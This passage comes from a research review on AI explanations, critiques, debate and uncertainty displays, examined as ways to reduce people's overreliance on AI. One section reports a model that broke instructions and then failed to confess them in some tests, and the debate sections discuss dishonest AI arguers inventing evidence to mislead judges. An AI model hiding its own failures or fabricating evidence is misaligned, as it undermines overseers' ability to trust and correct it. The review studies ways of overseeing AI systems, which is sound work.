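Contrastive explanations did not reduce overreliance. How often people accepted correct suggestions can't have changed much either, because overall accuracy was nearly the same and most of the AI's suggestions were right.

The way the simulated AI's mistakes were designed may have hidden a benefit of contrastive explanations. When the AI was wrong, it suggested the wrong exercise that people were most likely to pick, and the explanation compared this with their second most likely wrong choice, so the right exercise did not appear in the explanation. Buçinca and colleagues think people took the better of two bad options. The experiment therefore does not show what happens when the AI is wrong and the user's own idea is right,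 in which case a contrastive explanation would mention the right answer but argue against it.

Answering first didn't protect people from overreliance in this experiment, although it had seemed to in the earlier nutrition experiment. This time, the explanation addressed each person's answer and gave reasons why the AI's was better. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that this made the explanation more persuasive and cancelled the benefit of answering first.

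The clearest benefit came afterwards, when people worked without AI. Those who had read contrastive explanations with a predicted alternative got 47% of the questions right, compared with 39% after one-sided explanations (p = 0.02), a difference of 0.4 right answers out of five. It is less clear whether predicting the alternative caused the improvement. Another group read comparisons with a randomly chosen exercise and scored 41%, which was not quite significantly lower than 47% (p = 0.09). However, a random exercise was often a sensible choice for the character, which would have narrowed the gap.

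Greater skill could reduce overreliance later, because people who know more are better able to check an answer. But the last questions came immediately after the others and involved no AI advice, so the experiment doesn't show that the skill lasts or that it helps people catch the AI's mistakes.

### Evidence without a recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues that contrastive explanations are still a form of persuasion because they compare every alternative with the AI's choice and give reasons why the alternative is worse. They don't help users compare two other options or learn the reasons in favor of an option the AI rejected.

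Miller illustrates the alternative with two hypothetical friends. Bluster always tells you what the right decision is and defends that view, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, then gives you the evidence for and against it. Miller calls software that behaves like Prudence "evaluative AI". It need not recommend anything. It can narrow the options to a few plausible ones, and the user decides which to examine.

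Miller's example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions that highlights three of seven possible diagnoses. A doctor who selects basal cell carcinoma sees that the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support this diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. The doctor can then look at the evidence for and against melanoma.

The proposal draws on research about how experts decide. In a 2003 study that Miller cites, trainee anaesthetists who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The best trainees quickly formed a hypothesis and then looked for evidence against it, which evaluative AI is meant to supply.

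Miller acknowledges that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that weighing several options takes more effort than reading one recommendation. He therefore recommends the approach for infrequent decisions with fairly high stakes. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) also notes that decision makers may prefer a simple recommendation. When Miller asked an audience of over 100 people which friend they would prefer, only three chose Bluster, but people may choose differently when they are busy.

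Two experiments on evaluative AI reached different results. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, asked people to judge whether houses had a low, medium or high price from six features, such as age and location. One group saw the AI's prediction with the evidence for it. Another saw the evidence for and against all three prices but no prediction. The researchers measured the evidence that a feature *x* gives for a price category *h* as

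$$\text{weight of evidence} = \log \frac{P(x \mid h)}{P(x \mid \text{not } h)}$$

Suppose 60% of expensive houses are new, but only 20% of other houses are. Newness is then three times as common among expensive houses, so its weight is the natural log of 3, or about 1.1, in favour of a high price. A negative weight would be evidence against a high price.

People who saw the evidence for all three prices made better decisions and relied less on the AI's mistakes than people who saw its prediction, though underreliance rose slightly. However, the three price categories were equally common in the data, so a person who added up the weights for each would generally arrive at the AI's hidden prediction. Hiding a recommendation doesn't remove its influence if the evidence points to it, and misleading evidence can still lead people to the wrong answer.

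*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) followed Miller's proposal more closely by letting people choose which evidence to see. Participants estimated the probability that each of four people earned more than the median income, based on 20 characteristics. They could earn up to £6 extra for accurate estimates. One group got no AI help, and the other four got a recommendation, evidence, both, or two buttons that revealed the evidence for and against. Kornowicz predicted that the group with buttons would decide best but found no significant improvement, and people made little use of the evidence.

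The results may differ partly because Le and colleagues showed evidence by default, whereas Kornowicz's participants had to ask for it. The tasks also differed, and an improvement is hard to detect with only four estimates per person. Neither experiment let people check the evidence itself. A chart of weights shows only the AI's assessment of each feature, whereas the fact-checkers who were helped by quotations without a verdict in the Google DeepMind study could read the sentence that settled the question.

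### Both sides of a factual claim

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested two-sided explanations on claims that people had written to be hard to verify. Eighty crowdworkers, 16 in each of five groups, judged 20 claims each, half of them true. The first group had no help. The second read ten Wikipedia passages, much like web search results. The third read a one-sided explanation, which gave ChatGPT's verdict and reasons based on the same passages. The fourth read two texts by ChatGPT, one arguing that the claim was true and one that it was false. The fifth read both the passages and the one-sided explanation.

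ChatGPT's verdicts were right for 78% of the claims. The table separates people's accuracy on claims where the verdict was right from their accuracy on claims where it was wrong, including for groups that never saw the verdicts.

| | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
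| Two-sided explanation | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% |

Two-sided explanations significantly raised accuracy, by 21 points over one-sided ones, when ChatGPT was wrong, and significantly lowered it, by 14 points, when ChatGPT was right. Under the break-even rule, they improve overall accuracy only if the AI is right less than 21/(21 + 14), or 60%, of the time. ChatGPT was right 78% of the time, and at that rate the figures in the table imply that people judged about 69% of claims correctly with two-sided explanations and 76% with one-sided ones. Bansal and colleagues had seen the same pattern in their pilot with beer reviews.

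Two-sided explanations also did no better than the Wikipedia passages, regardless of ChatGPT's verdict. But people spent about two and a half minutes on each claim with the passages, compared with one minute with the one-sided explanation.

Si and colleagues conclude that two-sided explanations reduce overreliance but make people less accurate when the AI is right. People given these explanations agreed with ChatGPT less often, but were no better at telling its correct verdicts from its wrong ones, an ability measured by discrimination (d′). Each claim is either true or false, so anyone who answered wrongly where ChatGPT was wrong agreed with it. The one-sided group therefore agreed with 87% of ChatGPT's correct verdicts and 65% of its wrong ones, which gives a d′ of 0.74. The two-sided group agreed with 73% and 44%, which gives a d′ of 0.76. The group given Wikipedia passages had a higher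 d′ of about 0.91, but with 16 people per group, the difference could be due to chance.

The experiment can't show whether the second argument caused the drop in agreement, because the two-sided group also saw no overall verdict. Withholding the verdict alone might have had the same effect.

### Arguments before a conversation

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) let people question the AI after reading its arguments. In the first of their two studies, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The researchers had tested the language model on every question beforehand, and they gave each person three questions it had answered correctly and one it had answered incorrectly.

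All participants gave a first answer and a probability. Half then read a model's arguments for both answers. Everyone then chatted freely with a model and gave a final answer. The researchers expected the arguments to counteract confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs.

People who read the arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others. But the preregistered test compared how much each group's accuracy rose from first to final answer, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.43). Neither group did better than the model alone, which was right 75% of the time. The arguments made people move less towards the model's answer.

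Recchia and colleagues found that people were more accurate with the arguments on questions the model had got wrong (p < 0.001), and found no corresponding loss on questions it had got right. If the whole four-point difference came from the quarter of questions where the model was wrong, the gain on those was about 16 points. That would be a real improvement in people's ability to tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones, and a better result than Si and colleagues found. However, Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison, and each person saw only one question that the model had got wrong. If the model were right 95% of the time, a one-point loss on its correct answers would cancel the gain, and this experiment could not have detected a loss that small.

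The conversations also make it harder to tell what effect the arguments had. Across both groups, people gave the right answer in 72 cases where the model had originally been wrong. In 20 of these, the model supported the right answer during the chat and did not clearly contradict itself later, so people were right to agree with it. In 40 others, people got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the answer from its replies, or both. Its errors would have been harder to catch if it had defended them more consistently.

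The arguments made people's stated probabilities less accurate. Recchia and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between the probability a person gives and what turns out to be true, so lower is better. The average score was 0.376 with the arguments and 0.329 without them (p = 0.006). People without the arguments trusted the model more, and the researchers point out that this helped them because the model was usually right.

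### Exam problems beyond the reader's ability

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) kept the AI's answer on screen in every condition, which makes it easier to isolate the effect of the opposing argument. They showed secondary-school graduates problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. Participants knew enough to follow an explanation, but most could not solve the problems.

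Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Four of the answers were right. People earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. One group of about 25 people saw only the answers. Four other groups of the same size each also saw either the full reasoning, a summary of it, a one-sided explanation or a two-sided one. The last two columns are calculated from the acceptance rates.

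| | Correct-acceptance rate | Wrong-acceptance rate | d′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the two-sided explanation accepted more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw only the answer. So did people who saw the summary or the full reasoning, though the full reasoning lowered acceptance of wrong answers by only 0.2 points. These figures contradict Palod and colleagues' statement that no other condition achieved both, and their claim that only the two-sided explanation genuinely improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

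Discrimination was about the same with the full reasoning (0.57) as with the two-sided explanation (0.54), and overall accuracy was 60% with both. The main difference was in response bias, *c*. People who read the full reasoning accepted both right and wrong answers more readily. People who read both sides accepted answers about as readily as those who saw only the answer.

This pattern makes sense if the argument against an answer mostly cancels the persuasive effect of the argument for it. Readers would still learn something from the content but would lose the extra inclination to accept the answer. That could be useful, but it achieves less than teaching people to recognise errors.

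Even these comparisons are uncertain. Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgements, so each d′ has a margin of error of roughly ±0.35, which is much larger than the differences between the four kinds of explanation.

Only the appendix reports significance tests. They compare the two-sided explanation with each of the other conditions, using a regression that allows for differences between people and between questions.

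| Two-sided explanation compared with | Measure | p |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided explanation | Wrong acceptance | 0.017 |
| Answer only | Accuracy | 0.032 |
| Answer only | Wrong acceptance | 0.156 |
| Answer only | Correct acceptance | 0.112 |
| Full reasoning | Accuracy | 0.933 |

The first two results favour two-sided explanations, but they are fragile. The appendix reports 15 such tests and mentions no correction for multiple testing. It also includes simpler comparisons of the raw percentages, whose uncertainty ranges include zero. Calculated from those percentages, the first two p-values would be about 0.12 and 0.15. The regression's p-values may be too small, because its uncertainty ranges are narrower than the raw data would suggest, while allowing for differences between people and questions normally makes them wider.

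Taken at face value, the rates suggest that whether a two-sided explanation helps depends on what it replaces. Compared with seeing only the AI's answer, it led people to accept more correct answers and fewer wrong ones, so it would help however accurate the AI was. Compared with a one-sided explanation, it lowered wrong acceptance by 11.1 percentage points but also lowered correct acceptance by 6.3. The AI in the experiment was right half the time. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate AI, two-sided explanations would lead to more errors than one-sided ones once the AI was right more than 64% of the time (11.1/(11.1 + 6.3)). With an AI that was right 95% of the time, people who read both sides would wrongly reject about 60 more answers in every 1,000 and wrongly accept about 6 fewer. If a wrong acceptance did five times as much harm as a wrong rejection, the threshold would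 rise to 90%.

### When the AI must argue for a false side

In a two-sided explanation, the AI argues both for and against its answer, so one of the arguments always supports a false conclusion. This helps readers only if they tend to find the argument for the true conclusion more convincing.

Si and colleagues give an example of how seeing arguments for both sides can help a reader judge a claim. The claim, which was true, was that only one spacecraft had visited Neptune and that the planet had more than 13 moons. ChatGPT's case against it cited proposals for future missions as proof that several spacecraft had been there, and said that 14 known moons contradicted "more than 13". A careful reader could dismiss both points without knowing anything about Neptune.

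Another claim was that Joe Torre ranked third in baseball history with 2,326 wins as a manager. The text in favour repeated this rank, and the text against gave his rank as fifth. Fifth was correct, but readers had no way to tell from the two texts which to believe, and some participants believed the wrong one.

People most often decided between the two sides by picking the more convincing text (42% of the reasons given). In another 27%, both texts supported the same answer because ChatGPT had failed to argue for the false side as instructed, which gave readers a strong clue. A model that follows such instructions better would remove this clue, and it might also avoid blunders like the one about Neptune's moons. Ajwani and colleagues found that GPT-4 was already much better than GPT-3.5 at making wrong answers convincing. More capable models could therefore make two-sided explanations less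 informative, unless they also get better at making the true side stand out.

The opposite problem is that balance can cast doubt on a plain truth. One of the exam problems that Palod and colleagues used asked for the value of

$$\int_{-\pi/2}^{\pi/2} \frac{x^2\cos x}{1+e^x}\,dx$$

The AI's answer, π²/4 − 2, was right, and the first half of its two-sided explanation gave a sound derivation. The second half was meant to explain why the answer might be wrong. Since it wasn't, the AI listed mistakes that someone could have made but that weren't in the derivation, such as misusing the symmetry of the function or getting a sign wrong, which would give π²/4 + 2. A reader who knows calculus could use the list to check the derivation, but other readers would learn only that there are many ways to go wrong, as there are with any hard problem.

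Doubts of this kind might even unsettle people who know the answer. When participants said they knew the answer to a problem immediately, they judged the AI correctly 80% of the time if they saw only its answer and 62% of the time if they saw the two-sided explanation. These percentages probably come from a few dozen judgements at most, so the gap may be due to chance. Participants who thought they could solve the problem with more time judged the AI correctly more often with the two-sided explanation (64%) than with the answer alone (47%).

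How much an argument against the answer should count depends on how often the AI is right. If it is right with probability *a*, Bayes's rule gives

$$\text{odds that the answer is right} = \frac{a}{1-a} \times L$$

where *L* is how many times more likely the AI is to produce this pair of arguments when its answer is right than when it is wrong. If it argues equally well either way, *L* is 1, and the reader should ignore both arguments. With an AI that is right half the time, anything that pushes *L* below 1 is a reason to reject the answer. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the odds start at 19 to 1, so rejecting the answer makes sense only if *L* is below 1/19. A reader who treats two equally good arguments as a toss-up would wrongly fall from 95% confidence to 50%.

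Showing the cases for and against an answer side by side, at equal length, can lead readers to doubt sound answers. Si and colleagues and Palod and colleagues both asked for a case against every answer, even if that case was weak. An AI that could report finding no serious objection would avoid raising unwarranted doubts. But it would also have to detect its own errors, and it may be least able to judge its answers on the questions it gets wrong.

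## AI critiques and debates

An AI critique needs to point to a fault in the answer itself, so that the reader has something to inspect, rather than list mistakes that someone might have made. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from programming. A user wants a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's function checks whether the file's full path starts with those characters. The critique quotes this check and explains that a folder with a similar name would pass it. A programmer can confirm the fault by thinking of a folder called "/safedir2", whereas a general warning about security holes would have left them to search the whole function.

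### From a critique to a decision

After the AI answers, a critic, which may be the same model or a different one, looks for faults in the answer. The reader checks what the critic reports, then accepts or rejects the answer.

The critic can miss an error, and the reader may then trust the answer more because it seems to have passed a review. This is most likely when the critic shares the blind spots of the model that answered. If a model takes ST elevation as proof of a heart attack, it may overlook pericarditis both when it makes the diagnosis and when it reviews it. A different model trained on similar text can have the same blind spots. A model can still catch some of its own errors, because recognising a mistake is often easier than avoiding it.

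A critic can also invent faults or raise trivial complaints. Even if a trivial complaint is true, such as that a summary leaves out a minor detail, it can lead a reader to reject a good answer.

False alarms from an AI critic matter more as the AI it critiques improves. As a hypothetical example, suppose an AI is right 95% of the time, and its critic reports a serious fault in 80% of wrong answers and 20% of correct ones. In 1,000 answers, the critic will flag 40 of the 50 wrong ones and 190 of the 950 correct ones. A reader who believes every critique will reject almost five correct answers for each wrong one. A reader who checks each reported fault and judges 90% of them correctly will reject 36 wrong answers and 19 correct ones. Whether the critic helps or harms therefore depends on whether the reader can check the faults it reports.

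### Critiques for paid evaluators

OpenAI produced two early studies of critiques to help the people who rate AI answers during training. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh et al., 2022) trained a model to summarise passages and criticise summaries. One summary described a story's setting as a medieval kingdom. The model's critique was that the summary should mention that the setting was a video game, which a reader could confirm from the story's reference to "Minecraft Steve".

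The researchers asked labelers, people paid to evaluate AI output, to list every fault they could find in a summary. Some labelers also saw up to eight critiques written by the model, which they could adopt or edit. In some summaries, a person had deliberately hidden a flaw.

| | Without AI critiques | With AI critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler found the hidden flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
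| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Invalid criticisms per summary | 0.23 | 0.39 |

Critiques helped labelers find real flaws without making their criticisms noticeably less reliable. But labelers also wrote more criticisms in total, so the number of invalid ones rose by about 70%. If people reject an answer as soon as they believe it has a flaw, the additional invalid criticisms could make them reject more correct answers. The comparison can't show whether this would happen, because all the summaries in it contained a flaw.

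Labelers also judged the model's own summaries more harshly when they saw critiques. They found fault with 78% of these summaries instead of 54%, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Some of this harshness was probably deserved, but there was no independent list of flaws to show how much.

Saunders and colleagues also compared how well models could tell whether an answer was flawed with how well they could point out the flaw. The results suggest that models could detect some flaws without describing them, so a weak critique is poor evidence that an answer is sound. There was no clear sign that this gap closed in larger models.

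### Finding more bugs and inventing more

McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, to review computer code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. The contractors then rated several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew where the bug was, they could see which critiques had caught it. The researchers trained a second model to predict these ratings, and trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the second model would score highly.

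CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. McAleese and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the humans' shorter reviews, and to a lesser extent to unfamiliar code libraries and the difficulty of the bugs. On code with errors that ChatGPT had made itself, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons.

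Critiques that made more claims caught more bugs, but they also contained more invented or trivial ones. The researchers controlled this trade-off by generating 28 candidate critiques for each piece of code and choosing the one with the highest value of

$$r + \lambda n$$

where *r* is the predicted quality of the critique, *n* is the number of passages it criticises, and *λ* is a setting. A higher *λ* favours longer critiques, which find more real bugs and raise more false alarms. The researchers did not know which setting would help evaluators most.

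Contractors who could delete, edit or add to CriticGPT's comments caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone, and reported fewer invented or trivial problems. They still reported more false problems than contractors who worked without CriticGPT, so they evidently recognised some of its mistakes but not all of them.

CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT answers, mostly on topics other than code, that one person had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second person read the answer and the critique. In 24% of these cases, the second person found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison probably overstates the effect of reading a critique, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. Some raters may also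 have believed critiques that were wrong.

The main tests used only code with known bugs, so they show that critiques help people find errors, but not how often critiques would make people reject sound code. Without that second measure, the tests can't establish whether critiques make people better at telling sound code from faulty code or only more suspicious of all code. The participants were also paid to find faults, whereas someone using a chatbot at work usually wants to finish a task.

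### Advice on what to check

Some assistance tells people what to investigate without identifying an error in the AI's answer. Recchia and colleagues tested this in their second study, with 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom. Each person answered 48 two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban. For each one, they gave an initial probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They knew that the AI was usually but not always right. Its actual accuracy was 75%.

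Half of the participants also received a list of research questions from GPT-4, ranked by importance. For example, one problem depended on whether two Lojban words meant "cry" or "scream", and the list suggested looking up both. This advice didn't help, as people who received it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others. Ten people who did their research without any AI help also averaged 73%.

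In both groups, people became more confident in the AI's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people who found support for any of the AI's claims became more confident in its conclusion. This is the same problem as in the pericarditis case.

An exploratory analysis gives a further reason for caution about the research questions. People who received them moved towards the AI's answer less than the other group did when it was right (p = 0.028), but just as much when it was wrong.

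The quality of the advice may have been partly to blame. Experts thought only about 40% of the research questions were likely to point a non-expert in a useful direction. Motivation may also have mattered. In the first wave of the study, people with the advice did slightly but significantly worse than those without it (72% against 74%). In the second wave, which offered $15 for each right answer and had slightly different instructions, there was no significant difference. A precise critique might have worked better than a list of topics, but the experiment did not test this.

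### Training models to report their own failures

Training that rewards answers for looking good gives a model little incentive to report its own faults. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to reward honesty separately. After GPT-5 Thinking answers, a system message prompts it to write a "confession" that lists the instructions it should have followed, whether it followed each one, and anything it was unsure about. During training, a separate model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score does not affect the reward for the answer, so admitting a failure does not reduce the model's reward.

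In one example, the user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labeled each sentence "(12)" or "(18)", but some of the counts were wrong. In its confession, it wrote that it had not met the requirement. A reader could check this by counting words, but the labels would have discouraged many people from doing so.

In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke instructions and then did not confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all cases, not just those in which it broke instructions. If it had broken instructions in 20% of cases, for example, it would have hidden or overlooked 22% of its failures.

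OpenAI reports that most missed confessions happened when instructions were ambiguous or the model did not recognise its mistake. This limits how much confessions can reduce overreliance, because many wrong answers are mistakes the model has not recognised. For example, a model that wrongly diagnoses a heart attack, without recognising the error, would not confess to it. Its report might even increase overreliance if it marked every instruction as followed and the reader took this as confirmation of the diagnosis.

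The announcement describes confessions as a tool for monitoring models and reports no test with users. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, adds more analysis of the training and a preliminary comparison with monitoring a model's written reasoning. Neither the analysis nor the comparison would show whether reading a confession helps people make better decisions.

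### How debate is meant to work

A reader who can't tell whether a critique is valid might benefit from hearing a reply. In debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers, and each can attack the other's claims before a judge decides. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The method depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose. Telling the truth is the best way to win if an honest debater can usually show the judge where the other side is wrong.

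Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge can question it. In the experiments with human judges described below, the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer about half the time. This makes the comparison fair, because one side in every debate is also wrong, but it makes consultancy far less reliable than an ordinary chatbot.

### Debates with human judges

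In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used human debaters as stand-ins for more capable future AI. The participants, mostly members of New York University's debate team, argued about science-fiction stories that the judges had not read. Debaters could quote short passages, which the interface marked as genuine. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, in which a single expert argued for one answer (p = 0.04). Debates were also about a third shorter than consultancies.

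In about half of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get a dishonest consultant to reveal the key evidence. In a debate, the opponent could supply that evidence. However, in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had overlooked or misused important evidence. Debate therefore depends on a good critic as much as a single critique does.

Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared when GPT-4 argued instead of people. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 was poor at defending wrong answers in consultancies, where judges accepted only 13% of them, compared with 40% when people defended them. It was also poor at debating, because it often repeated quotations or failed to address the other side's points.

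Better AI debaters later gave debate a clear advantage over consultancy. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) used the same kind of task with a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo. For each argument, the system generated 16 versions and kept the one that another model judged most persuasive. Human judges were wrong in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference to the judges' accuracy.

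*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on a subject that people already had views about. Its 68 judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, assessed claims such as that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical masks. GPT-4o argued with the help of reference sources. Judges were right 70.1% of the time after a debate and 60.0% after a consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one side. Debate's advantage was 15 points among people with mainstream views, but among sceptics it was 4.7 points and not significant (p = 0.2).

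### Rebuttal or hearing both sides

Part of debate's advantage over consultancy could come from hearing both sides, even if neither responds to the other. With one argument, a judge has to decide whether it is good enough to accept, and a general readiness to accept leads to mistakes. With two, the judge can choose the better one. Signal detection theory gives the accuracy to expect from this comparison as

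$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ turns a position on the normal curve back into a percentage, and *d′* is how well judges distinguished right from wrong consultants. The table applies the formula to the three comparisons that report how judges responded to right and wrong consultants separately. For the human consultants, the correct-acceptance rate assumes that exactly half argued for the right answer.

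| Who argued, and about what | Correct-acceptance rate, consultancy | Wrong-acceptance rate, consultancy | Accuracy expected from hearing both sides | Actual accuracy, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, stories | 88% | 40% | 84% | 84% |
| GPT-4, stories | 74% | 13% | 89% | 78% |
| GPT-4o, COVID-19 | 84% | 63% | 68% | 70% |

Debate did about as well as the formula predicts in two cases and much worse in the third, so rebuttals may have added little. But the calculation is rough because it assumes that each side in a debate is as informative as a consultant. In the story experiments, debaters had half as much space per turn as consultants, so rebuttals may have made up for the shorter arguments.

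An experiment could separate the two effects by showing people both arguments without rebuttals. Recchia and colleagues report that this condition was the strongest alternative to debate tested in a 2024 study by Arnesen and colleagues.

### Debate compared with an AI that is usually right

The consultants in these experiments were wrong about half the time, which gives debate a large advantage. If *H* and *F* are the correct- and wrong-acceptance rates in consultancy, and the AI is right with probability *a*, people who hear only its argument will be right

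$$aH + (1-a)(1-F)$$

of the time. In the COVID-19 experiment, this exceeds debate's 70.1% once the AI is right on more than 70% of claims. With the human debaters, the threshold is about 86%. These figures assume that people respond to arguments in the same way when the AI is more accurate.

Suppose GPT-4o were right on 95% of 1,000 COVID-19 claims. People given only its argument would accept about 31 of its 50 wrong answers and reject about 153 of its 950 correct ones. With debate, they would accept about 15 wrong answers and reject about 284 correct ones. Debate would be better only if accepting a wrong answer were at least eight times as harmful as rejecting a correct one.

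People who knew that the AI was very reliable would probably accept more of its answers, but this would also make consultancy harder to beat. A realistic test would therefore compare debate with open consultancy, in which an AI argues for the answer it considers correct. Recchia and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no published method for supervising AI that had outperformed open consultancy in tests with human judges and a modern frontier model.

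### Persuasion and quotations

The case for debate may become stronger as AI becomes more persuasive. When Khan and colleagues made consultants more persuasive, the accuracy of AI judges fell, because consultants improved more at defending wrong answers than right ones. When they made debaters more persuasive, accuracy rose, because debaters improved more at defending right answers. Khan and colleagues tested this only with AI judges. Michael and colleagues saw a similar pattern with human judges. Accuracy rose in debates and fell in consultancies when skilled human debaters replaced GPT-4, but neither change was statistically significant.

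The value of persuasion may depend on whether the judge has evidence they can trust. In Khan and colleagues' system, a program marked quotations that matched the story exactly, and judges knew to trust only those. AI judges were less accurate when debaters could use arguments but no quotations, because it was easier to lie. They were most accurate with quotations alone. Similarly, people in the fact-checking experiment benefited from selected quotations but not from the AI's reasoning and verdict.

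A story also contains all the evidence needed to settle a question about it. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a different version of the story and the judge could not tell. Someone who asks a chatbot about medicine or law may also be unable to detect invented evidence unless the debate cites sources they can open and understand.

### One critique instead of a debate

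Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested a format in which one AI solved a problem and defended its solution, and a critic then said whether it agreed. Neither AI had to argue for something it considered wrong. The judge could see the whole problem and had to decide whether the solution was correct. All the judges were AI models weaker than the ones they judged.

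One study compared debate with open consultancy on programming problems and visual logic puzzles, using five pairings of stronger and weaker models. In three pairings, debate made the judge significantly better than open consultancy did at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. As a useful intervention should, debate reduced judges' endorsement of wrong solutions, by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the rate at which they rejected correct ones stayed roughly the same.

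Debate had no detectable benefit in the other two pairings, where the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and so could add little. The judges also checked less of the work themselves when there was a critic. In a sample of correct verdicts by the judge gpt-oss-20B, reviewers found signs of checking in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic but only 16% to 31% with one. The judge tended to summarise the two sides' arguments instead of testing them.

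Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Judges reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether or not they saw later rebuttals. Replacing the critic with a second consultant did not produce the same benefit on the programming problems, so the benefit did not come from more text or computing power. Elasky and colleagues conclude that a single independent critique may be able to replace debate on tasks like these while using fewer resources.

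A single critique would also be easier to add to a chatbot, but the experiment can't show whether people would check it, as the successful judges did, or treat it as one more opinion. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT deleted some of its false alarms, but they were experienced programmers and could run the code.

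## Showing how uncertain the AI is

An uncertainty display can warn users that an answer may be wrong before anyone has found the mistake, whereas a critique helps only if the critic has found a fault. The user then has to decide what to do with the warning.

### Formats and signals

| Format | Example | Where the signal comes from | What the user should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "73% confident" | Token probabilities, repeated sampling or the model's own estimate | Weigh it against their own confidence |
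| Hedge | "I'm not sure, but..." | The model's own wording, or a phrase that software matches to a score | Check hedged answers more carefully |
| Highlighting | Doubtful words in red | Token probabilities | Check the marked passages |
| Disclaimer | "Remember to verify this information" | None, since every answer gets the same text | Check everything |
| Explanation of uncertainty | "Two sources disagree about the date" | Token probabilities, plus an analysis of the evidence | Look at the conflict and settle it |

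A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. On a multiple-choice question, software can read the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" and treat the highest as the model's confidence. This works less well for longer answers, where a low probability may only mean that the model could have put the same fact in other words. One way to avoid this problem is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and use the probability of "true" as the confidence.

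With repeated sampling, software runs the same question through the model several times and counts how often the answers agree. If seven of ten attempts produce the same diagnosis, the display shows 70%. Each attempt uses computing power, and if the model makes the same mistake every time, the display shows 100%.

The easiest method is to ask the model how confident it is. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) had models choose from ten phrases, from "no chance" (0–10%) to "almost certain" (90–100%). But *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) points out that a stated figure may reflect a learned way of talking rather than anything inside the model. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites tests of seven leading models in which stated confidence failed a validity check every time, and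 reports that token probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones substantially better.

### Calibration and discrimination

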